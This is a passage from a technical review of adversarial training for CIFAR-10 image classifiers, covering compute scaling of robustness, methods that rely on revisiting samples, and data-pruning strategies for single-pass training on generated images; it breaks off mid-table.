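These results suggest that the problem grows as models improve. An attack can fool a weak network with patterns that people don't notice. A more robust network isn't fooled by those patterns, so the attack has to change features that matter to people too. The share of invalid images therefore depends on the network as well as on CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 budget, and a list of invalid images made with one network may not apply to another.

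Bartoldson and colleagues nevertheless propose leaving such images out of the benchmark. Without the 727, their network scores 79.49% instead of 73.71%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both scores had to rise, because the network got all of these images wrong and they were chosen partly because people failed to recognize them. A fairer version would have independent raters check all 10,000 attacked images, including those the network classified correctly.

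Invalid images may also occur in training. In one example, the ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and training would still have taught the network to answer "horse". The team didn't measure how often this happens. If it is common, new samples bring a small but steady supply of misleading labels, and using each sample only once doesn't prevent this.

### A slower estimate from a fixed dataset

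A slightly earlier study found even less benefit from compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, the loss, the activation function, the length of training and the number of attack steps, and trained with and without 1 million generated images. They then divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

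$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02. A model at 60% would rise to 61.4%. Getting to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute.

Wang, Pang and colleagues had already passed 70% using 50 million images from a better generator. Their network was the same size as the largest in the study by Debenedetti and colleagues, and they used about five times the compute of that study's longest runs. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most 1 million generated images, so extra compute could go into larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes through the data, but not into new samples. In the formula by Bartoldson and colleagues, a larger network trained on the same images reduces only the first of the three parts of the loss.

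Debenedetti and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a network's robustness from its training settings. The most useful predictors were whether training used generated images, which loss it used and how many parameters the network had. Robustness also grew faster with compute when training included generated images. The choice of loss and the averaging of weights made a large difference without generated images but mattered less with them, while network size mattered more.

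Part of the gap comes from experimental error. When the team followed a published recipe by Gowal and colleagues as closely as they could, their model reached 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, and they couldn't find out why. They also trained each configuration only once, since the largest took more than 16 days on four GPUs. Errors of this size can easily change an exponent as small as 0.01, which was rounded to one digit and fitted over a hundredfold range of compute.

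The two studies share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura, and agree that compute alone won't make CIFAR-10 classifiers as robust as people. They differ on how much robustness more compute can add, and most of that difference seems to come from whether the supply of training images grows with the compute budget.

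## Methods that depend on seeing a sample again

When the supply of images grows with the compute budget, a training program may never return to an image it has used. Many methods for improving robustness assume that it will, because researchers designed them for CIFAR-10 runs that use every image 100 times or more. Whether they still work in single-pass training depends on their per-sample history, meaning what the program has to store about an image at one visit for use at a later one. The methods fall into three groups:

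- Stored-history methods save something about an image and use it when the image comes back, usually an epoch later.
- Replay methods use an image several times in a row and then drop it.
- Single-visit methods need only what the program computes while the image is in the current batch.

Methods that store a history for each image can't work as designed if training never repeats an image. Replay and single-visit methods can still run, but some of them are mainly meant to reduce robust overfitting, which is already slight when images are new.

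### Attacks that continue from the last epoch

The attack takes up most of the compute in adversarial training, so several methods spread its steps over many epochs. One of them is ATTA, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, based on a simple observation: a perturbation that fools a model in one epoch usually still works in the next. They attacked saved copies of a model from the previous three epochs and tried the results on the current model, where the perturbations kept more than 93% of their strength. ATTA therefore treats each image as follows:

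1. Load the image together with the perturbation from the last epoch.
2. Crop and mirror both at random, in the same way.
3. Continue the attack from there for k steps, often just one, staying within the budget around the original image.
4. Update the weights on the attacked image.
5. Undo the cropping and mirroring, and store the new perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, the program discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs, because perturbations from early in training become less useful as the weights change. When the program didn't undo the cropping and mirroring, the old perturbation no longer lined up with the picture, and robust accuracy fell from 50.96% to 42.55%.

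ATTA carries each image's adversarial perturbation over from one epoch to the next. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch, accumulated over ten epochs, raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack. Training with ATTA took 134 minutes and reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20, while ordinary PGD-10 training took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.07%. Only part of the time saving comes from reusing perturbations, because ordinary training with a one-step attack took 435 minutes and the ATTA runs lasted only 40 epochs.

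Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, proposed a similar scheme called the single-step epoch-iterative method. It takes one step of size ε/n₁ per epoch and starts again from the original image after n₂ epochs. With n₁ = 10 and n₂ = 20, the perturbation needs ten epochs to reach the edge of the budget, which leaves ten more to improve it.

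In single-pass training, each attack takes only its first step. ATTA's first step covers about half the perturbation budget, and the epoch-iterative method's covers a tenth. Taking all the steps in one visit would restore the attack's strength, but 12 steps take as much compute as 24 forward passes, compared with two for a single step, and Zheng and colleagues wanted to avoid that extra compute.

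A substitute that uses less compute is to take a single attack step from a different starting perturbation. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, compared three starting points on CIFAR-10. One was the perturbations from the previous batch, which need no per-sample history because they belong to other images.

| Starting perturbation | Best AutoAttack accuracy | Final AutoAttack accuracy |
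|---|---|---|
| Previous batch (other images) | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| Same image, previous epoch | 47.94% | 46.83% |
| Same image, momentum over all previous epochs | 49.00% | 49.00% |

Using an image's own perturbation from the last epoch raised robust accuracy by half a point at the best epoch but gave no gain by the end of training. Using the full history raised it by 1.5 to 1.8 points but somewhat lowered clean accuracy. It also needs a lot of memory, as *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. A perturbation has as many values as its image, so at one byte per value, a set of 50 million CIFAR-sized images would need about 154 gigabytes.

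Even random noise is a good starting point for the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained on one-step attacks and tested with PGD-50. Robust accuracy was 0% when the training attack started from the unaltered image, 42.37% when it started from the previous batch's perturbation and 44.01% when it started from random noise. They concluded that the attack mainly needs to start somewhere other than the original image.

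Random starts are less reliable in long runs. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, training with random starts collapsed after about 70 epochs, while training that started from the previous batch's perturbations finished without collapsing. Their method also penalizes differences between the predictions at the start and end of the attack, so the penalty may explain part of the difference. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) adds momentum across successive batches, which requires storing only one extra batch of data.

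### Budgets that change with each visit

Two other methods store a perturbation budget for each image. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argued that 8/255 is too much for some images and too little for others. If a picture of a bird lies close to the boundary with "deer", training the model to answer "bird" everywhere within 8/255 makes it misclassify some deer. The right budget for an image isn't known in advance, so their method, IAAT, finds it by trial and error. At each visit, the program does the following:

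1. Attack the image with its stored budget plus γ. If the model still classifies it correctly, propose this larger budget.
2. Otherwise, attack with the stored budget. If the model classifies the image correctly, propose keeping that budget.
3. If both attacks succeed, propose the stored budget minus γ.
4. Move the stored budget a fraction β of the way towards the proposal.

For CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues set γ to 1.9/255 and β to 0.1, so a budget changes by at most

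$$\beta\gamma = 0.1 \times \frac{1.9}{255} = \frac{0.19}{255}$$

per visit. Starting from zero, it would need 8/0.19 ≈ 42.1, and therefore 43 visits, to reach 8/255, even if the model withstood every attack. Without the smoothing in the last step it would need five.

IAAT trains with a fixed budget of 8/255 for the first five or ten epochs, then adjusts the budgets. The average budget settled at about 11/255, and an image needs at least 16 visits to reach that level. After a single visit, its budget is 7.81/255, 8/255 or 8.19/255. Single-pass IAAT is therefore almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, except that it first runs one or two trial attacks on every image.

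*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) would do much worse. It starts every image's budget at zero and raises it by 0.005 (about 1.3/255) each time an attack at the higher level fails, up to a limit of 8/255, which takes seven visits to reach. If each image came up only once, the model would never train against anything stronger than 1.3/255, less than a sixth of the budget in the usual test. CAT also softens an image's label in proportion to its budget. It moves 31% of the label's weight to a random mixture of classes at 8/255, but at most 5% on the first visit.

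The table gives the budgets that an image can have after different numbers of visits, in units of 1/255.

| Visits | Training run with about this many uses | IAAT, starting from 0 | IAAT, starting from 8 | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single pass | up to 0.19 | 7.8 to 8.2 | up to 1.3 |
| 4 | DataComp-1B | up to 0.8 | 7.2 to 8.8 | up to 5.1 |
| 14 | CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated images | up to 2.7 | 5.3 to 10.7 | up to 8 |
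| 43 | – | up to 8.2 | 0 to 16.2 | up to 8 |

For a single pass over the data, the table supports Maroto and Frossard's objection to both methods. But their own main experiment uses each generated image about 14 times, which is enough for CAT to reach its limit and for IAAT to adjust its budgets noticeably.

Giving up IAAT would mainly reduce clean accuracy. IAAT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while its accuracy under PGD-1000 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. The evidence for CAT is weaker. Cheng and colleagues report 73.38% accuracy under PGD-20 for one version, but only 61.88% when the attack used Carlini and Wagner's loss. A gap that large suggests plain PGD was a poor test of this model. Cheng and colleagues also found that varying the budget without softening the labels did little for robustness.

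A training program can choose a budget in several ways without waiting for an image to return. It can use an already trained model to estimate each image's margin in advance, as PUMA does. It could also keep one budget per class. On CIFAR-10, a class appears about 13 times in a batch of 128, so its budget would get 43 updates within four batches. But images in the same class differ a lot, and a class average would miss those differences. IAAT's budgets for individual images spread further apart as training went on.

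The program can also search for the right budget during a single visit to a sample. Cheng and colleagues say that an earlier method, MMA, does this with a line search. Halving the range from 0 to 16/255 five times would determine the budget to within 0.5/255, but five ten-step attacks take as much compute as 100 forward passes, compared with 27 for an entire TRADES step. Counting the steps the ordinary training attack needs before the model makes a mistake takes much less compute but gives a rougher estimate.

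One part of IAAT works even if the model has not seen the sample before. If the model misclassifies an unaltered image, IAAT trains on that image without attacking it.

### Labels averaged over past predictions

The label averaging that Dong and colleagues used against robust overfitting also needs repeated visits. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) gives the procedure in two formulas. For each image, the program keeps a running average z of the model's predicted class probabilities and updates it once per epoch:

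$$z(x) \leftarrow \eta\, z(x) + (1-\eta)\, p_\theta(x)$$

It then adds a penalty to the loss on the attacked image x′:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + w\,\big\|p_\theta(x') - \hat z(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where ẑ is z rescaled so that its entries add up to one, and η and w are constants. If the model was unsure about an image in earlier epochs, the penalty discourages it from becoming very confident later. The program switches the penalty on near the first cut in the learning rate, which is about when robust overfitting usually begins on CIFAR-10.

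In a single pass, there are no earlier predictions to average. If z starts at zero and the program updates it before computing the loss, ẑ is the current prediction on the unaltered image. The penalty then measures how much the attack changes the prediction, so the method would be a variant of TRADES that uses squared differences instead of the KL divergence in the second term.

Another model can supply soft labels for images the model being trained has never seen. It could be a separately trained network or a copy of the model with weights averaged over recent training steps. The averaged copy is a natural replacement because it combines many past versions of the model and needs only one extra forward pass per image.

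It's less clear that single-pass training needs a replacement. Dong and colleagues gained almost eight points of final accuracy by preventing a decline late in training, but Wang, Pang and colleagues saw no such decline in their runs with 500,000 or more generated images. Soft labels might still help when an attacked image no longer clearly shows its labelled class, which can happen even if the model sees each image only once.

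### Replaying each batch

"Free" adversarial training gets its attack almost for nothing by using each batch several times in a row. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, started from the fact that one backward pass can produce both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image. Ordinary adversarial training runs separate passes for the two. Their method repeats these steps m times on the same batch:

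1. Run the images, with the current perturbation added, forward and backward once.
2. Use the weight gradient to update the model.
3. Use the image gradient to move the perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.

The last perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next. To keep the total number of updates the same, Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m, the number of times each batch is used in a row. With m = 8, a 200-epoch run goes through the dataset 25 times but still uses each image 200 times.

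| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Free training needs no per-sample history between epochs, so it can run on a stream of new images, but it has to use each image more than once. The number of times in a row it trains on each batch is m. At m = 1, every perturbation comes from a different batch, and Shafahi and colleagues treat this case as ordinary training. With m = 8, a run of 100 million draws would cover only 12.5 million distinct images, each used eight times.

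When images are plentiful and training makes a single pass, replays take the place of new images, whereas on CIFAR-10 they replace later visits to the same image that would have happened anyway. Eight replays take 24 units of compute by the earlier count of forward passes, and one PGD-10 training step without TRADES takes 23. For about the same compute, each new image can therefore get either eight updates on weakly attacked versions or one update on a strongly attacked version.

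CIFAR-10 models begin to overfit after about 90 uses of each sample, far more than eight, but those 90 uses were spread over many epochs. Consecutive uses also risk making the model adapt to the current batch and forget earlier ones. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) found that robustness grew unsteadily during training with m = 8 and attributed this to forgetting.

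A one-step attack from a random start uses each image once per epoch instead of replaying it, but needs a second backward pass. When Wong and colleagues sped up both methods with the same techniques, training with this attack reached 46.06% in 12 minutes, compared with 46.18% in 21 minutes for free training. Free training remains a standard baseline, and *SORA* included it in 2026, with m = 8.

### Methods that need only the current visit

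TRADES compares a model's predictions on the original and the attacked image within one training step, so it works the same way whether or not the model sees the image again. The same is true of methods that weight images based on the current attack. Geometry-aware reweighting, for example, counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the model misclassify an image. An image misclassified after one step probably lies close to a class boundary and gets a large weight, while one still classified correctly after all ten gets a small weight. Training runs the attack anyway, so the count adds almost no computation. MART, another method of this type, gives its penalty more weight when the model assigns a low probability to the correct class of the unaltered image.

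Weight averaging does keep a history, but of the model instead of the images. After each update, the program computes

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

and uses the averaged weights for testing. With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. It smooths out the noise from individual batches, which is useful even if every batch is new. Maroto and Frossard use both TRADES and weight averaging in their experiments with generated images.

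Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes three stages for each batch:

1. Attack the images with PGD as usual.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and find a small change v to the weights that raises the average loss on the batch. In each layer, v may be at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights.
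3. Compute the gradient at the altered weights, then apply it to the original ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{batch}}(\theta + v)$$

Here η is the learning rate and γ is a constant unrelated to the γ in IAAT. One step is enough to find v, so AWP adds about three units to the 23 for a PGD-10 training step. AWP leads the model towards a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

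The argument for AWP is based on the gap between training and test robustness. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images. Models in flatter regions of the loss landscape had smaller gaps, but a small gap isn't enough for high test robustness. Early stopping gave the flattest region and the smallest gap of the methods compared, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because it ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%.

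AWP can still run in single-pass training, but the gap it was meant to close is gone when every batch is new. It might help in other ways, for example with the difference between generated images and photographs.

### Do they still help when overfitting is small?

Early stopping is the clearest case. It needs no per-sample history, but it gives no benefit when accuracy doesn't fall late in training, as in the runs with 500,000 or more generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weight averaging also becomes less important with generated images, but it still has some use.

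AWP has been partly tested with 500,000 extra web photographs. When Carmon and colleagues trained with these images, they did not see the robust overfitting (a decline in robust accuracy late in training) that occurred without them. Their model scored 59.53% under AutoAttack. *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that adding AWP, with the same kind of network and images, gave 60.04%, and that RWP, a later form of weight perturbation, gave 60.36%. The paper's own method reached about 60.75%.

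These gains of 0.5 to 1.2 points are small compared with the nine points that Wang, Pang and colleagues lost to overfitting when they trained on the photographs alone. But the scores come from separate projects, and half a point could reflect other differences in training. The networks also saw the images more than once. A direct test would train two networks on a single pass of generated images, one with AWP and one without, and give the one without AWP about 13% more new images so that both runs used the same compute.

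## Choosing which samples to leave out

When a generator can supply more images than a training run can use, choosing at random may select many that teach the model little. Pruning means removing samples from the training set before or during training. Researchers usually score every sample for difficulty and then remove either the easiest or the hardest. Easy samples, which a model classifies correctly with little trouble, seem redundant. Hard samples, which it keeps getting wrong, may have wrong labels or be learnable only by memorization.

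### Scores and the training they need

Classification difficulty is the share of epochs in which a model misclassifies the sample:

$$\mathrm{CD}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_t(x) \ne y\big]$$

Here ŷ_t is the class the model predicts at epoch t, and the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. EL2N ("error L2 norm") is the length of the difference between the predicted class probabilities and the one-hot label, usually averaged over about ten networks trained for about ten epochs each. The forgetting score is the number of times a model gets a sample wrong after getting it right.

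Dynamic uncertainty measures how much the model's confidence in the correct class fluctuates. If p_k is that confidence at epoch k, the score takes the standard deviation over a window of J epochs, then averages over all windows in a run of K epochs:

$$P_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\big(p_{k-j}-\mu_k\big)^2}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{K-J}\sum_{k=J}^{K} P_k$$

where μ_k is the average confidence in the window, and J is usually 10. An image that the model always classifies correctly with high confidence gets a low score, but so does one that it always gets wrong with the same confidence. Removing low scores can therefore cut both ends of the difficulty ranking.

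All four scores were designed for repeated data, and most of them break down if the model sees each sample once.

| Score | Training it normally uses | Value after one visit |
|---|---|---|
| Classification difficulty | Most or all of a run | 0 or 1 |
| EL2N | About 10 epochs, 10 networks | One noisy reading |
| Forgetting | A whole run | Always 0 |
| Dynamic uncertainty | At least 10 epochs | Undefined |

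Even the single readings would be hard to compare, since the model gets most images wrong early in training but not later. An image's score would partly depend on when the model saw it.

Using a model that has already been trained avoids this problem because it can score every image at the same stage. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (*Beyond neural scaling laws*, 2022) grouped ImageNet images by their features in a pretrained network and scored each image by its distance from the nearest group centre. This takes one forward pass per image and no labels. The score matched the best label-based score as long as at least 70–80% of the images were kept, while most other scores did poorly on ImageNet.

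### Why pruning easy samples can work so well

Sorscher and colleagues also worked out the theory for a perceptron, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sign. A "teacher" perceptron labels random Gaussian inputs, and a "student" is trained to recover the teacher's weights from these labeled samples. The important quantity is α, the number of samples per weight. A sample's margin is its distance from the teacher's boundary, so hard samples have small margins.

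Without pruning, the student's test error falls in proportion to 1/α. If the angle between their weight vectors is φ, the student and teacher disagree on a random input with probability φ/π. Only the inputs they disagree on reveal the student's errors. These inputs become rarer as the student improves, so halving the error takes about twice as many samples.

The student and teacher disagree mostly on inputs close to the teacher's decision boundary. If we keep only the samples in a narrow strip around that boundary, and narrow the strip as the dataset grows, a roughly constant share of those samples is informative, and each further batch of kept samples cuts the error by about the same factor. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of samples kept.

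If the program always keeps the same fraction, the error drops quickly at first and then goes back to falling as 1/α. To sustain the exponential gain, the strip has to keep narrowing, and by the same geometry a strip half as wide needs about twice as many candidates for each sample kept. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of samples trained on, but not with the number scored. This gain also requires plenty of data. When samples are scarce, training on the hard ones leads to overfitting, and it is better to keep the easy ones. A ResNet-18 trained on parts of CIFAR-10 showed the same switch.

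A poor score also limits the gain. Sorscher and colleagues ranked samples by their margins under a probe perceptron whose weights were at an angle to the teacher's. When the angle was 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brought no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%. Real networks showed a similar effect on SVHN. When the EL2N scores came from a network trained for only four epochs, the error fell no faster than a power law, but this limit didn't appear when that network was trained for 40 epochs.

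*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores generally works badly once 30% or less of the data is left, which is where the exponential gain should be largest. Sorscher and colleagues beat power-law scaling with real networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, but they could remove only about 20% of the ImageNet images without losing accuracy. All of these results come from ordinary training, not adversarial training.

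### Attacks that cross the true boundary

Maroto and Frossard repeated the perceptron experiment with adversarial training, using FGSM attacks on a student with 200 inputs. Their teacher's only non-zero weight is on the first input, so a sample's margin is the size of that input. An attack with budget ε changes every input by ε and can push any sample with a margin below ε across the teacher's boundary, leaving the sample with a label that is now wrong.

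With a tiny budget of 0.001, adversarial training helped the student slightly, and pruning easy samples still gave an exponential gain. With a budget of 0.01, the exponential gain disappeared, and heavy pruning of easy samples became worse than no pruning as the dataset grew.

Under the Gaussian distribution, about 0.8% of samples have a margin below 0.01. These do little harm in the full dataset, but pruning easy samples keeps all of them and removes samples with larger margins, so they make up a larger share of the data that remains.

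| Share of samples kept, hardest first | Largest margin kept | Kept samples the attack can mislabel |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.126 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.025 | 40% |
| 0.8% | 0.010 | 100% |

The exponential gain needs a very narrow strip, and in a very narrow strip most labels are wrong after the attack.

When Maroto and Frossard also removed every sample with a margin below ε, the exponential gain returned. The attack still moves the remaining samples towards the boundary but can't push them across it. A sample with a margin just above ε ends up almost on the boundary but keeps a correct label, which makes it about as informative as a sample can be.

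Pruning hard samples never gave more than power-law improvement. It avoids the wrong labels but leaves the student with samples far from the boundary. With a budget of 0.01 and plenty of data, it did no better than keeping every sample. The extra filter made no difference because pruning had already removed the samples below ε.

The experiment measured how well the student's weights matched the teacher's rather than accuracy under attack. It also used the teacher's exact margins, which are unknown for photographs.

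### Easy, hard and random pruning on CIFAR-10

For images, Maroto and Frossard first used classification difficulty in place of the margin. They trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 1 million generated images, and measured robust accuracy with a C&W attack. They called images "easy" if a model had misclassified them in less than 2% of epochs, and "hard" if it had misclassified them in every epoch.

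| Images removed | Share removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random | 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Hard | 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easy | 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Easy and hard | 34% | 87.13% | 58.39% |

None of the pruned sets gave a more robust model than the full one. Pruning easy images raised clean accuracy by a point but lowered robust accuracy by more than a point, while removing the same number at random lowered each by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Pruning hard images lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robustness. It helped in roughly the first 100 to 150 epochs, but by the end it was worse than randomly pruning the same number.

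Removing both ends worked in the perceptron experiment, but here it did only about as well as random pruning. The images misclassified in every epoch make up 12% of the dataset, compared with 0.8% in the perceptron case. According to Maroto and Frossard, many of them have small margins but would have kept their correct class under attack, so this cut also removes useful images. Their method, PUMA, keeps such images and uses weaker attacks on them.

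Pruning hard samples improves robustness on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the 10,000 hardest images, and robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36% while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

Their explanation is memorization. The model reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, and 0% when they were left out. They also trained networks on only 10,000 images. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was similar whether these were the easiest images (78.46%) or the hardest (77.60%). With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 39.56% after training on the easiest images and 8.68% after training on the hardest, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

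If the harm comes from memorizing hard images, it should shrink when the model sees each image only a few times, which fits the result with 1 million generated images. Filtering may also have contributed to that result. Maroto and Frossard's settings suggest that they used the 1-million-image set that Wang, Pang and colleagues had filtered by classifier confidence. If so, the filter had removed most of the worst images before Maroto and Frossard began pruning.

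Lee and colleagues keep the hard images and soften their labels instead of removing them. Their method leaves the easiest image's label unchanged and moves more of the label's weight to the other classes as difficulty rises. On CIFAR-10, this gave 54.03% robust accuracy, compared with 52.56% for removing the hardest tenth of the images partway through training. Softening the labels barely lowered clean accuracy, but the method first has to record the model's mistakes on each image for 90 epochs.

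### Passing scores to similar images

A score that needs many epochs can still be useful on a large dataset if the program computes it for a small part and estimates the rest. Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, did this for 2 million generated CIFAR-10 images:

1. Train adversarially on 100,000 other generated images and, in a separate run, on the original photographs. Record the model's confidence under attack at each epoch and compute each image's dynamic uncertainty.
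2. Use a pretrained network to turn every image into a list of features.
3. Give each unscored image the average score of its nearest scored neighbours in feature space, 13 of them for the usual kind of attack.
4. Keep the million images with the highest scores, either overall or within each class.

They then trained a WRN-28-10 on the selected images and tested it with AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255.

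| 1 million images chosen from 2 million | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 90.86% | 63.13% |
| By score | 91.22% | 62.29% |
| By score, within each class | 90.50% | 63.56% |

The best version beat random pruning by 0.43 points. That gain is probably more than luck, since Wang, Pang and colleagues, whose training program Nieth and colleagues copied, found a standard deviation of 0.12 points between repeated runs. When attacks were limited by overall size instead of per pixel, the gain was 0.49 points, and a second score, based on the frequencies in the confidence curve, gained 0.59. These gains depended heavily on keeping the classes balanced. Without balancing, the selected images did worse than random ones under the per-pixel attack and only 0.1 to 0.2 points better under the other. Sorscher and colleagues had the same problem on ImageNet, where every score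 they tested made the classes less balanced.

Wang, Pang and colleagues got a larger gain, reaching 64.05%, simply by using all 5 million images from which Nieth and colleagues took their 2 million. If the final runs were equally long, using more of the images would have been better than choosing among them. Even the plain confidence filter behind the published 1-million-image set gave 63.35%, about half the improvement over random pruning.

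The estimated scores are also rough. In a smaller test, Nieth and colleagues took 50,000 generated images and compared estimated scores with true ones.

| Share removed | Random | Estimated scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47.95% | 50.39% | 52.26% |
| 50% | 45.37% | 42.11% | 48.52% |

At 50%, the share removed in the main experiment, pruning by estimated score did worse than random pruning. Averaging over neighbours pulls every estimate towards the middle, so the method has trouble finding the images with extreme scores, which matter most when a large share is removed. With 2 million images, the harm may have been smaller simply because a million were left.

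*Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to larger datasets with ordinary training. On ImageNet, computing true dynamic uncertainty, removing half the images and training on the rest took 1,367 minutes, longer than training once on everything. Estimating the scores from a tenth of the images cut the time to 581 minutes, but accuracy was 58.51%, compared with 58.56% for random pruning. Estimating them from a fifth of the images took 687 minutes and gave 58.74%. They found the largest errors on unusual images, such as those with odd backgrounds or several objects.

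### What pruning saves

A TRADES step costs 27 forward passes per image, and pruning adds the cost of scoring, including for images that the program then throws away. If scoring one image costs s forward passes and the program keeps a fraction k, it has to score 1/k images for each one it keeps. In single-pass training, each kept image therefore costs

$$27 + \frac{s}{k}$$

forward passes. With s = 1, a trained classifier looks at each image once. With s = 21, the program runs a full ten-step TRADES attack on each image, which is a reasonable guide to scores based on attacks.

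| Share kept | Cost per kept image, s = 1 | Cost per kept image, s = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28.3 | 53.3 |
| 50% | 29 | 69 |
| 20% | 32 | 132 |
| 10% | 37 | 237 |

Compared with training on every candidate once, pruning saves compute whenever k is below 1 − s/27. This requires discarding 4% of the images when s = 1 and 78% when s = 21.

With an unlimited supply of images, though, the alternative to pruning is to train on a random image, which takes 27 passes. Every form of pruning then takes extra compute, and the selected images have to be good enough to make up for it. Keeping half the images with s = 1 takes as much extra compute as 7% more draws. Wang, Pang and colleagues gained 1.8 points from doubling the number of draws, so 7% more would add roughly 0.2 points, and a gain of 0.43 would justify the scoring. With s = 21, the same compute would cover 2.6 times as many random images,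 which would add perhaps 2.4 points. No pruning method tested on large generated datasets has come close to that gain.

The training run that produces the scores also takes compute, which is easy to overlook. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues put the overhead for the 2-million-image experiment below 6%. But in their tests of dynamic uncertainty, Nieth and colleagues trained for 300 epochs on the original photographs, which is 15 million draws, three-quarters as many as in a 400-epoch training run. That much compute is worthwhile only if many later runs, or a much larger pool of images, can use the same scores.

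Generating the images also takes computation. According to timings from Wang, Pang and colleagues, generating one image takes as much processor time as about 48 forward passes of a WRN-28-10. Keeping half of the freshly generated images means generating two for every one used. With s = 1, this raises the total from 75 passes per training image to 125.

Using each kept image several times spreads the compute spent on scoring over more draws, but it also changes the effect of pruning. Most experiments on generated data fix the number of draws. Maroto and Frossard trained for 20 million draws whether or not they had pruned, so removing 22% of the images saved no training compute and instead raised the average number of uses per image from 19 to 24. Pruning reduces training compute only if the run is also shorter. Sorscher and colleagues found that models trained on pruned data often improved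 when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, which gives up the saving. The improvement levelled off before that point, so a shorter run could keep part of the saving.

### Choosing which images to attack

A program can also score images within the current batch, with no stored history, but this saves little time if it attacks every image before selecting any. Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, attacked every image in a batch, mixed the attacked and unaltered versions, and updated the weights only on the half with the highest loss. This cut training time by 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds, because the attacks take up most of the time and none of them was skipped. A method that ranked the images in a separate training run took 39,971 seconds.

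More recent methods choose which images to attack before running the attack, and train on the rest without attacking them. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked a quarter of each batch, favouring images for which the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class had similar output scores. On CIFAR-10 this gave 40.25% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter.

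Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that an image can look safe by this measure while the model's output changes sharply nearby. They alter each image x in a way that preserves its class, for example by mirroring it or erasing a patch, to get x̃. They then compute

$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x - \tilde x\|_2 + \eta}$$

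where f gives the model's output scores and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program attacks the images with the highest values. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with 20% of each batch attacked in the selective methods.

| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.87% | 36.09% |
| Random 20% | 71.44% | 31.95% |
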